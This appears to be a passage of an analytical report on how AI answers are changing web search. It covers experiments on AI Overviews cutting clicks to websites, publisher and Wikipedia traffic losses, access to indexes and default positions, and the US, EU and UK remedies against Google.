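OpenAI has a very popular product but, unlike Google, little advertising revenue to protect. In February 2026 it began testing ads in the United States for adults on ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest subscription, Go. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer. OpenAI says that advertisers can't influence the answers and that it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

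In March, Reuters reported that the test had passed $100 million in annualized revenue after about six weeks. That was fast for a new advertising business, but Google earns $100 million from search in about three and a half hours. Battelle wrote in September that OpenAI's ads were off to a "decent start" but had to succeed because the company was under financial pressure and hoped to go public.

OpenAI has no older ad business to protect, so it can show few ads or sell them cheaply. Google loses revenue unless its ads in AI Mode earn as much as those on an ordinary results page. Both companies need advertisers to find that ads beside an AI answer lead to sales. If OpenAI can prove this, it will also strengthen Google's case, since the same shops could buy space in AI Mode through the Google accounts they already have.

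### What happened to smaller search engines

Neeva showed that good AI answers don't bring in customers by themselves. Two former Google executives founded it as an ad-free search engine funded by subscriptions. It added cited AI answers in early 2023, and in the test by Liu and colleagues that spring, its citations were about as good as Perplexity's. In May 2023 it announced that it was closing its search engine, and the data company Snowflake bought the business. Its founders said it was easier to persuade people to pay for a search engine than to persuade them to try a new one.

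DuckDuckGo, which competes on privacy, added short AI summaries in 2023 and a separate chatbot later, and lets users switch both off. It has stayed in business since then but hasn't become a serious rival to Google. Its share of searches worldwide was still below 1% in 2025, according to StatCounter. Outsiders can't judge how AI answers have affected its revenue, because it is a private company and doesn't publish regular accounts.

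Baidu is the most worrying example for Google. The share of Baidu's mobile results pages with AI-generated content rose from 35% in April 2025 to 64% in July, while the company was only beginning to sell ads in that content. Its online marketing revenue, most of which comes from search, fell 15% year over year in the second quarter of 2025 and 18% in the third. Baidu's management told investors that the move to AI search would reduce revenue in the short term.

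AI answers explain only part of that fall. Baidu's advertising revenue was already shrinking before the change, in a weak Chinese economy, as people searched more within social media and video apps and asked chatbots such as ByteDance's Doubao. But Baidu also changed most of its results pages within a few months, before it had ads to put in the new answers. Google already had ads in AI Overviews when the overviews appeared on a much smaller share of its pages, and it kept AI Mode in a separate tab for a year. Its redesign of May 2026 was less cautious.

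## Do people still visit the websites the answers draw on?

People still visit these websites, but less often. When Google shows an AI Overview, people click through to other websites about 40% less than they would without it, and clicks on the links inside the Overview make up for little of the loss. Only some searches produce an Overview, so the loss across all Google searches was about a sixth in early 2026. Separate chatbots send even fewer visitors. In the American household data, only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit.

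### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

The best evidence comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). Agarwal and Sen paid 1,065 American adults who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension recorded their searches and clicks and randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search.

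The extension also recorded when it had hidden an Overview, so the researchers could compare the first two groups on the searches where Google had chosen to show one. They published a draft in April and a revision in June. The June figures in this table come from PPC Land.

| Searches that triggered an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search, April | 0.38 | 0.61 |
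| Clicks to other websites per search, June | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click, April | 72% | 54% |
| Searches with no such click, June | 73% | 54% |

The effect of an Overview is the change from what people do without one:

change = (clicks with Overview − clicks without) / clicks without

The April figures show a fall of 38%, from 0.61 to 0.38. In the June revision, clicks fell by 39.8% and zero-click searches rose by 34.5%. (These percentages come from unrounded figures, so the table gives slightly different ones.) Hiding Overviews raised clicks by about 66%, a larger percentage than the fall because it is measured from the lower number of clicks with Overviews shown.

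Two checks make other explanations unlikely. On searches with no Overview to hide, the first two groups clicked about equally often. When the researchers swapped the groups after the two weeks, clicks fell among people who started seeing Overviews and rose among those who stopped, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. Only about 60% of participants had kept the extension by then, Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. More than 95% of people in the two groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have adjusted their behaviour to suit the researchers.

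About 42% of searches triggered an Overview. Across all searches, people made 19% fewer clicks per search when Overviews were available (0.52, compared with 0.64 without them). Part of that gap is probably chance, because the groups also differed slightly on searches that had no Overview. The clicks lost on searches with Overviews amount to about 16% of all clicks. That loss will grow if Google shows Overviews more often.

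Extra searching could in principle make up for the lost clicks. People with Overviews averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, against 93 for people without them, but the margin of error is about 17 searches in either direction. Even with any extra searches included, searches that triggered an Overview produced fewer clicks per person when it was visible (16) than when it was hidden (23.5).

Clicks on ads did not change measurably. People clicked on only about two ads per hundred of these searches, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, reported that click rates on ads fell by 68% between June 2024 and September 2025 for queries with Overviews, but a comparison over time can't separate the effect of Overviews from other changes during that period.

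### Which websites lose the clicks

Nearly all the loss of clicks occurs when the Overview is at the top of the page, where Google puts it about 87% of the time. In the April draft, people made 0.32 clicks per search below a top Overview and 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the Overview was further down, hiding it made no difference. But Google chooses the position, so the searches with a lower Overview may have been of a different kind. Clicks on the first ordinary link fell the most, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search.

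The loss is also concentrated in searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. Google triggered an Overview for 53% of them, but for only 15% of searches for a particular website, such as a bank's, and 6% of searches to buy or do something. The last two kinds showed no measurable loss, though there were fewer of them.

Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence* that links inside the Overviews accounted for about 7% of clicks on these searches. That is fewer than 3 clicks per hundred searches, compared with a net loss of about 25. An individual site may do better. One site opted out of Google's AI features to find out how many visitors they had been sending, and the estimate was 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). The site's ordinary listings may have gained clicks after it opted out, so some of that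 21% might have come anyway.

### Did people miss the Overviews?

At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Removing the Overviews made no measurable difference to any of these ratings. Agarwal told Seufert that people might have forgotten small gains in convenience by the time they answered. The ratings also don't measure whether people found the right answer.

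The survey could detect a larger difference, because people in the AI Mode group gave ratings about one point lower. They also clicked less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.53 in the unchanged group, even though the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. These results are only exploratory. Many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or installed another one to get the ordinary results back, and those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less. People who choose AI Mode may also use it differently from people forced into it.

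### What Pew saw in ordinary browsing

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. People clicked on a search result on 8% of the pages that had an AI Overview and 15% of those that didn't. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of the pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one.

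These figures are observational, because Google decided which searches got an Overview. It favoured longer queries and those phrased as questions, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the query's length and wording and each person's habits. But "how tall is Mount Etna" and "how safe is Mount Etna" have the same length and form, and only the second is likely to send someone to a website.

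Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* quotes Google's reply that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Google did not say what the flaws were.

The later experiment suggests that differences between queries with and without Overviews did not distort Pew's result much. Among people who used Google unchanged, searches with an Overview got 40% fewer clicks than searches without one (0.38 compared with 0.63), close to the 38% drop that the Overviews caused. When Overviews were hidden, searches that would have shown one got nearly the same number of clicks as other searches. Pew's data may have had a different mix of queries, though, because Google showed Overviews on only 18% of searches at the time.

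Pew's percentages are a poor measure of how often people click. The researchers downloaded the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and counted a click only if the next page matched a link in the downloaded copy. They would have missed clicks on links that had since disappeared. If they missed such clicks equally often with and without Overviews, the comparison between 8% and 15% is still valid.

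### How many visits Wikipedia lost

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the effect on a single large publisher. Google made Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not do so in Germany or France that year. The researchers therefore compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles, and did the same with French, from December 2023 to December 2024:

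effect = (English visits after / English visits before) / (German visits after / German visits before) − 1

Monthly visits from search engines to the average English Wikipedia article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or 84.3% of the earlier level. Visits to the German versions fell to 89.2% of their earlier level. The effect relative to the German versions is therefore a loss of about 5.5% (0.843 / 0.892 − 1). The comparison with French gives a loss of 4.8%. Together, these estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month to English Wikipedia.

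Without the German articles, the fall would have looked like 16%, three times as large. Many of the losses that websites report are based on simple comparisons over time like this one. For example, Greenberg's *Wikipedia Traffic Drops 8% Year-on-year as AI Dominates Search* reports that Wikipedia attributed an 8% fall in traffic over a year to AI in search.

A 5% loss is compatible with the much larger effect in the browser experiment. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed Overviews on just some searches. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits from search would have fallen by about 13%, close to the 16% in the experiment.

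The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. An earlier version of the study, cited by Xu and colleagues, estimated the loss at about 15%. A comparison with Japanese articles, over a shorter period, gives 16.5%. The method assumes that the English and German editions would otherwise have changed at the same rate. If other factors had made them diverge by much more than 40% of the largest monthly change before May, the loss would no longer be statistically significant.

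Google's later launch in France gives weaker evidence of the same pattern. Fernandez (2026) reports in *AI Overviews* that the marketing software company Ahrefs compared data from 963 websites for the 28 days before the launch on 22 July 2026 and the nine days after it. The median click-through rate, the share of search appearances that led to a click, fell by 5.7%. On websites where more than a fifth of queries triggered an Overview, it fell by 23.1%. The period after the launch was short and fell during the French summer holidays, but a seasonal change alone would not obviously cause the largest drop on the websites most exposed to Overviews.

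News publishers have reported much larger losses. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*. This is the publisher's own figure for the worst case, not its overall traffic. Overviews can't explain all of the industry's decline. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) shows that after May 2024, publishers also lost visits from people who came directly to their sites.

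### When a newspaper runs the answer engine

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, tested AI answers on the Washington Post's website in October and early November 2024. All 37,561 readers in the trial searched the same archive of articles. An AI answer citing up to five articles appeared above the usual results for 10,922 randomly assigned readers.

These readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so each of them opened about 6% more articles overall (1.29 × 0.82 ≈ 1.06). After a search, they were 21 percentage points less likely to open an ordinary result and 14 points more likely to open a cited article. Clicks on cited articles therefore made up for about two thirds of the lost clicks, a far larger share than on Google. The share of searches followed by another search without an article click rose by 11 points. About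 a fifth of searches ended the visit, with or without an AI answer.

The AI answers also changed what people read about. The share of readers' attention that went to the ten most popular topics fell from 40.7% to 36.7%, but 55% of readers with AI answers encountered at least one widely read topic, compared with 37% of those without. Both results count an AI answer as read as soon as it appears on the screen, which probably overstates how much people read. If only the articles people opened are counted, slightly fewer readers with AI answers reached a widely read topic (35.1% compared with 36.9%), but their reading still shifted towards less popular topics.

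The Post can gain from AI answers because every extra search and every cited link keeps the reader on its website. On Google, an extra search benefits Google first, and the resulting clicks go to many different publishers. Lee and colleagues warn that people might use an outside answer engine more without reading more from publishers. Also, people searching a newspaper's website have probably come to read, whereas many Google users only want a fact.

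### Are the remaining clicks more valuable?

Reid (2025), Google's head of search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that the total number of clicks from Google to websites was "relatively stable" compared with the year before. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", where the user doesn't quickly return to the results. In April 2026 she told a Bloomberg podcast that AI Overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page, finds a quick fact and leaves. Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* notes that Google had published no data to support this.

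The revised browser experiment tests the claim directly. If Overviews mainly removed short visits, people without Overviews should have made a larger share of them. Instead, the two groups were about the same:

- About 4 in 10 clicks led back to the results page.
- About 18% of visits ended within ten seconds, with no further activity.
- The time people spent on the websites showed no statistically significant difference.

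Short visits also can't account for most of the lost clicks. Without Overviews, people made 62 clicks per hundred searches, and about 11 of those led to visits that ended within ten seconds. With Overviews, they made 25 fewer clicks. Even if all the short visits had been among those lost, about 14 of the lost clicks would have led to longer visits. Some short visits remained, however, making up 18% of visits with Overviews.

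This doesn't rule out a small improvement in quality. Time on a website is also hard to measure accurately, and the researchers didn't record what matters most to many publishers, such as whether a visitor subscribed or bought something. Google could still be right if the visitors it sends now subscribe or buy more often, but it would have to publish the figures to show this.

Reid's statement about the total number of clicks could be true even if Overviews remove many of them. If they remove 16% of clicks, Google can still send the same number by handling 19% more searches (1 / 0.84 ≈ 1.19). When searches are growing, a stable total therefore doesn't rule out lost clicks. Some sites can also lose traffic while the total is stable, and Reid acknowledged that traffic was moving from some sites to others, including forums, videos and podcasts.

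### Will there be fewer pages to draw on?

Some people expect AI answers to undermine the websites those answers draw on. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues this for an extreme case in which people get everything through a chatbot. Websites would lose their visitors, and with them income from advertising, subscriptions and donations. Their owners would then publish less or worse material, and the AI answers that depend on it would deteriorate too.

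The experiments give strong evidence that AI answers reduce visits, particularly in searches for information where the answers rely on other people's pages, but there is less evidence about income. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a website funded by advertising would earn $0.9 million to $3.1 million less a month, or roughly 1 to 3 cents per visit, if it lost as many visits as Wikipedia, which carries no advertisements. Xu and colleagues report that the music site Stereogum blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and that the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. These are the publishers' own accounts, and a survey of premium publishers found a much smaller median fall of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025.

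It is harder to show that losing readers makes people write less. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that Wikipedia's volunteers are more motivated when more people read their work. They also cite studies in which people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, after ChatGPT came out, but those people probably stopped posting because they could ask the chatbot, not because they had lost readers. Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more views than others after its launch, but the evidence that volunteers edited them less is weaker.

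Some sources may even gain. Both the number of comments on Reddit and the number of people writing them increased after Overviews began to draw on its discussions. Overviews cite and link to Reddit unusually often, although it doesn't usually rank among the top ordinary results. More comments mean more material for future answers, at least on subjects that people like to discuss.

Nobody has shown that AI answers have become worse because web pages disappeared, so this claim still rests on theory. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how AI answers could erode the web's content. It also mentions an earlier model in which shared knowledge can collapse because AI removes the incentive to learn, but in another, AI takes over the easy tasks and the overall quality of what people contribute can improve.

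A smaller supply of pages would harm some answers more than others. A chatbot can do without one of a hundred pages about removing a wine stain, but if the only reporter who attends a town's council meetings loses her job, there may be no page that records what happened there. A count of web pages would not show this loss, especially as machine-written pages replace some of those that people stop writing. Payments from AI companies could keep some publishers going, but Agarwal and Sen point out that large publishers are better placed to negotiate them than small ones.

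## Who controls the indexes, web pages and default settings that a challenger needs?

Google controls most of what a challenger needs. A company that wants to compete with it needs an index to find pages, permission to read them, and a place on phones and browsers where people will come across its product. Challengers can rent an index or build a smaller one, but publishers increasingly want payment for their pages, and Google has the best default positions. Authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain have ordered Google to give up some of these advantages, but most of the orders are under appeal or have yet to take full effect.

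### Who has an index

Very few companies have crawled enough of the web to answer almost any question. Google and Microsoft run the main general indexes in the West, Baidu runs one in China, and Yandex runs one in Russia. Brave, which makes a privacy browser, has a smaller independent index, and Perplexity says its own covers hundreds of billions of pages. Some well-known search engines have no large index of their own. DuckDuckGo, for example, gets most of its links from Bing.

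Fetching and storing pages is expensive, but working out which pages are worth fetching and which should rank first is even harder. Search engines do this largely with data from their users. If people who search for a museum's opening hours keep skipping the first link and opening the third, the engine can move the third one up. In the American antitrust case against Google, the judge found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. Google therefore collects far more of this click data, especially for rare queries that a small engine may never have received.

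In 2024, OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results, and Google refused. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI wanted to answer 80% of ChatGPT's searches with its own technology but was still years from doing so.

A company that rents an index depends on a supplier that may also be a competitor. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Microsoft had threatened to cut off search engines that used Bing's results to build their own chatbots. On 11 August 2025, Microsoft closed the interface that sold those results to developers. The old interface returned a list of links and extracts, which a customer could reorder, mix with other results or give to any language model. The replacement passes the results to a language model on Microsoft's cloud service and gives the developer a written answer with links. The replacement launched at $35 per 1,000 requests, more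 than the old interface had cost.

DuckDuckGo and other large customers with separate contracts kept their access, so the change mainly hurt start-ups and small search engines. It also left Brave as one of the few sellers of plain results from an independent index. Anthropic listed Brave as a supplier when it gave Claude web search in 2025.

Other companies copy Google's results. SerpApi runs automated searches on Google and sells the results in a form that software can read. The Information reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had used SerpApi's data for ChatGPT. But by 2026, the small ChatGPT model that Chen and Koudas tested can't have relied much on copied Google results, because almost none of the pages it retrieved were among Google's top links.

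Google sued SerpApi in December 2025, alleging that the company had bypassed technical protections and resold material that Google licenses from others. SerpApi says it provides only what anyone can see in a browser without logging in. Google also built its index by copying other people's pages, but it lets site owners opt out. If Google wins, challengers will lose the cheapest way to get results as good as Google's.

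### Who may read the pages

A robots.txt file only asks crawlers to stay away, but a company that carries a website's traffic can turn them away. Cloudflare, which does this for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites in July 2025, unless the owner chose to let them in. It also began testing a system called pay per crawl, which works like this:

1. The crawler requests a page.
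2. Cloudflare replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The crawler repeats the request with a line accepting the price.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and pays the website.

A chatbot could search this way only if the price per page were very low. At one cent a page, the 26 pages per question that Chen and Koudas observed would cost 26 cents, several times what Google earns from an ordinary search. At a hundredth of a cent a page, they would cost about a quarter of a cent. A chatbot could also save money by reading fewer pages or reusing stored copies, if the website allowed it.

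Blocking works only if the website can recognise the crawler. In August 2025, Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, told all crawlers to stay out, and then asked Perplexity about the sites, and Perplexity gave details of their content. Cloudflare said that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, another program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser fetched the pages. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of an outside browsing service, and that fetching a page for a user is not crawling.

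Large publishers can negotiate licences instead. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp was worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. The Journal also reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Small websites have little chance of getting such deals. Pay per crawl is partly meant for them, as is Really Simple Licensing, a 2025 standard that lets a site state its terms in a form crawlers can read. But neither brings in money unless AI companies agree to pay.

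Google has been able to use most pages in its AI answers without paying for them. Its crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both AI answers and ordinary search results, so a publisher that blocks it disappears from both. Blocking OpenAI's search crawler loses a publisher only the few visitors ChatGPT sends. For a long time, the main alternative to blocking Googlebot was a "nosnippet" tag, which keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews but also removes the extract under its ordinary link.

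Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in September 2025, arguing that Google uses its power in search to make publishers supply material for its AI answers. Google replied that AI Overviews make search more useful and send visitors to a wider range of websites. Whatever the court decides, the arrangement has given Google an advantage over chatbot makers, whose crawlers publishers can refuse with little loss.

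### Who gets the default position

The default search engine is the one that a phone or browser uses unless the user changes it. The judge in the American case found that about half of US searches went through places where Google had paid to be the default. Google spent $26.3 billion on such agreements in 2021. In 2022 it paid Apple alone about $20 billion, mainly for the default position in the Safari browser. Apple received 36% of the advertising revenue from those searches.

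A challenger can't easily outbid Google to be a browser's default search engine because Google earns more from each search. Suppose Google makes $50 from 1,000 searches in Safari and pays Apple 36% of it, or $18. If a rival makes only $15 from the same searches, it can't match that payment even by giving Apple everything. Apple's head of services, Eddy Cue, testified that no price Microsoft could have offered would have made Apple switch to Bing. A chatbot that shows few advertisements can't easily outbid Google either, because it also earns less from each search.

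Similar agreements affect AI assistants. A Perplexity executive testified in 2025 that Motorola wanted to make Perplexity the default assistant on its phones, but that its contract with Google prevented it. Apple has let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT since December 2024. But in January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base new versions of Siri on Google's Gemini models.

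AI companies can avoid these agreements by launching their own browsers. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI released Atlas for Mac computers that October. Both browsers can send a question typed into the address bar straight to the company's AI. They are built on Chromium, Chrome's open-source code, which Google largely maintains. But people have to find and install a new browser, whereas Chrome comes with most Android phones. In August 2025, Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for Chrome, nearly twice what investors thought Perplexity was worth.

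A product can become popular without being a default. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users mostly through its own website and app. Defaults probably matter more for quick searches that people type without thinking about which service to use.

### The US search monopoly remedies

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He announced the remedies on 2 September 2025 and added details that December. The remedies last six years.

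- Google may not sign exclusive agreements to distribute Search, Chrome, its Assistant or the Gemini app. It may still pay to be the default, but only for a year at a time.
- It must give qualified competitors certain data from its index and about how users interact with its results. The index data include the addresses of pages but not a ready-made search engine.
- It must supply these competitors with search results for up to five years, for a limited and declining share of their queries.

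Google kept Chrome, which the government had wanted it to sell. AI companies can count as qualified competitors, so OpenAI could obtain through the court some of what Google refused to sell it in 2024. Small search engines would also benefit. Apple and the browser maker Mozilla benefit because they can still accept payments from Google.

The strongest objection is that Google can still buy the defaults. If it can outbid everyone because it earns the most per search, it can do so every year. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but end Google's sharing of advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states that sued alongside it want a ban on payments for default status. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their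 argument that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Vaheesan (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government.

Banning the payments might not help challengers much, though. Mehta worried that a ban would hurt the companies that receive them, and some of those companies might keep Google as the default anyway because their users prefer it, which would give Google the same position for free.

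Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling because, in its view, it won by having the better product. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues in a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In the lower court, they are still arguing over what the existing order requires. Google complains that the government is demanding more than Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

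### The EU order to share search data

The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, requires Google to share search data with other search engines. Google had offered a dataset since March 2024, but hardly anyone wanted it. One reason, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, was that Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. A question about fitting a particular loveseat into a particular van would almost certainly be excluded. The rule removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, which a small search engine needs most because it rarely sees them itself. The data were also four and a half months old on average when customers received them.

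On 16 July 2026, the European Commission set out in detail which search data Google must share. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the data cover what people typed, which results they saw, where these ranked and what people clicked. Google can hold the data back for a week, so they will be of little use for questions about the latest news. The price must reflect Google's extra cost of sharing, plus a reasonable return, but very large search engines may have to pay more.

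Chatbots that search the web are eligible to receive the data. An applicant must have at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU, and it must either have offered search there for two years or be a new company with more than €50 million in investment. ChatGPT's search feature is now just over two years old. Recipients may use the data for up to five years to improve their search services, but not to train general-purpose AI models or to copy Google's results systematically. They still need an index, because the data show which pages people found useful but do not include the text of those pages.

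The strongest objection is about privacy. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an interview in which Google executive Nick Fox said that people ask Google things they would not ask a spouse or a doctor, and that hackers could obtain the queries once they leave Google's data centres. He added that most of the companies receiving them would not be European. Google also complains that users have not consented, according to *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (Euronews, 2026).

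Shared search data have exposed people before. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters identified a woman from the searches listed under her number. The Commission's method is designed to prevent this. Google must separate the queries so that nobody can see which came from the same person, and remove queries that are very long or contain rare terms such as full names and street addresses. It must also make the location, device type and language vague enough that at least 1,000 users share each combination.

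A single query can still reveal something, and the Commission relies partly on contracts and yearly audits to make the remaining risk insignificant. The risk is therefore much smaller than in the AOL case, but keeping it small depends on every recipient securing the data. The rules also remove some of the rare queries that would help competitors most.

Google must start sharing the data in January 2027. It appealed in September 2026 and asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). If Google loses and still refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

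A second order from the same day deals with access to phones. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says rival assistants must be able to respond to a voice command and perform tasks in other apps, as Gemini can. About 60% of people in the EU have an Android phone. BTW Media reports that the order covers 11 functions and that most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027. Google has also appealed against this order, which it says weakens Android's security. An analysis published by Wolters Kluwer finds that the final version leaves Google with more control than the April 2026 draft did.

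### ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine"

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which puts duties on a challenger. The Act deals with risks to users, not with competition. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search feature, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

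OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to areas such as elections, public security and children's well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that OpenAI must undergo independent audits, publish a record of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. They expect the risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers. Researchers and publishers have the most to gain because they could learn which sites ChatGPT cites and how often.

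The main objection to the search label is that it fits only part of the product, since ChatGPT often answers without searching. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that the designation covers page retrieval but not conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less sure, because the law also requires OpenAI to assess "related systems", which could include ordinary chat. Under the narrower reading, the rules would cover a false answer about an election if ChatGPT had searched the web for it, but perhaps not if it had answered from memory.

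The designation doesn't give OpenAI access to Google's data or phones, and complying with it costs money. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could eventually come under the Digital Markets Act too, as Google does, but the test for that is separate and harder to meet.

### The UK rules on opting out of AI answers

Britain has gone furthest in separating Google's AI answers from its ordinary search results. In June 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) turned a proposal into a binding order. Publishers must be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary results, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

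According to the Chinese technology news site CBINEWS (*英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项*, 2026), the order also covers AI Mode and Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google must credit publishers with clear links and let them refuse to have their content used to fine-tune AI models. It has nine months to comply, until about March 2027, and plans to offer the opt-out worldwide. The EU opened an investigation in 2025 that is partly about the same problem.

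Publishers gain a new choice, and the CMA thinks it will help them negotiate payment from Google, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out* (2026). Other chatbot makers could benefit indirectly if Google had to start paying for pages as they do.

But a publisher that opts out alone may be worse off. Google can still write the AI Overview from other websites, and the Overview will still reduce clicks on the links below it. The publisher would not recover its lost clicks, and it would also lose any visits it got from links inside the Overview. Publishers would have real bargaining power only if so many of them opted out that Google's answers became noticeably worse. That is more likely for original news reporting than for facts that appear on hundreds of pages.

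The CMA is also working on defaults, and in September 2026 it updated its proposals to help people choose a search provider on Android phones and in Chrome (CMA, 2026). The consultation has closed. The regulator published the responses on 26 October and was still analysing them, according to the CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026). With a choice screen, challengers would not have to outbid Google, but most people may still pick the name they know. The EU has required such screens on Android phones for years, and the Commission still puts Google's share of search in Europe above 90%.

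## What was forecast for search engines, and how have the forecasts done?

Forecasts that chatbots would wreck Google's business within two or three years were wrong. The research firm Gartner predicted in 2024 that the use of conventional search engines would fall by a quarter by 2026, which was also wrong on the most natural reading. Sceptics were right that Google would remain the leading search engine, but often for the wrong reasons. Some thought that AI answers would cost too much to offer widely, but Google was doing so by the end of 2024.

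### The first predictions about Google

On 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gmail's creator, Paul Buchheit, wrote on Twitter that Google might be only "a year or two away from total disruption". *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines* (Hearing, 2023) quotes his prediction that an AI would take over the browser's address bar and use the old search engine in the background to find links and information to summarise. He expected results pages to become obsolete, as the yellow pages had. Google earned most of its money on results pages, so Buchheit thought it couldn't fully deploy AI without destroying the best part of its business.

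Buchheit's deadline passed at the end of 2024, and Google's search revenue grew by 10% in the following quarter. His description of the product was much more accurate. AI Mode works roughly as he said, and the new AI browsers put a chatbot in the address bar. It is still unclear whether he was right about money. Google has added AI answers to many results pages without losing revenue, but AI Mode earns less per query, and Google has not made it the default.

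Other forecasts were more cautious. Mollman (2022), in *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week*, thought people would sometimes prefer ChatGPT's answers, which could "dent" the use of search engines. The article quotes the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, who said chatbots would not replace search but that even 5% of Google's market share would be "a huge number". He also expected Google to catch up fairly soon. These forecasts have held up well. By OpenAI's figure, ChatGPT now handles about a sixth of searches on ChatGPT and Google combined. But Google's revenue rose, so losing share did less damage than Kantrowitz's remark suggests.

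### Forecasts about accuracy and citations

Early forecasts were more about Google's business than about the accuracy of chatbots. *Do Large Language Models Threaten Google?*, from early 2023, treats confident false answers as a problem that chatbots would have to overcome. A year later, Gartner's Alan Antin said that chatbots were becoming more reliable as they gained access to the live web.

Kale's tests with and without web search later showed that Antin was right. The hurdle was also real, but it held chatbots back less than one might have expected. By autumn 2026, more than a billion people a week were using ChatGPT, although chatbots were still making mistakes about voting rules.

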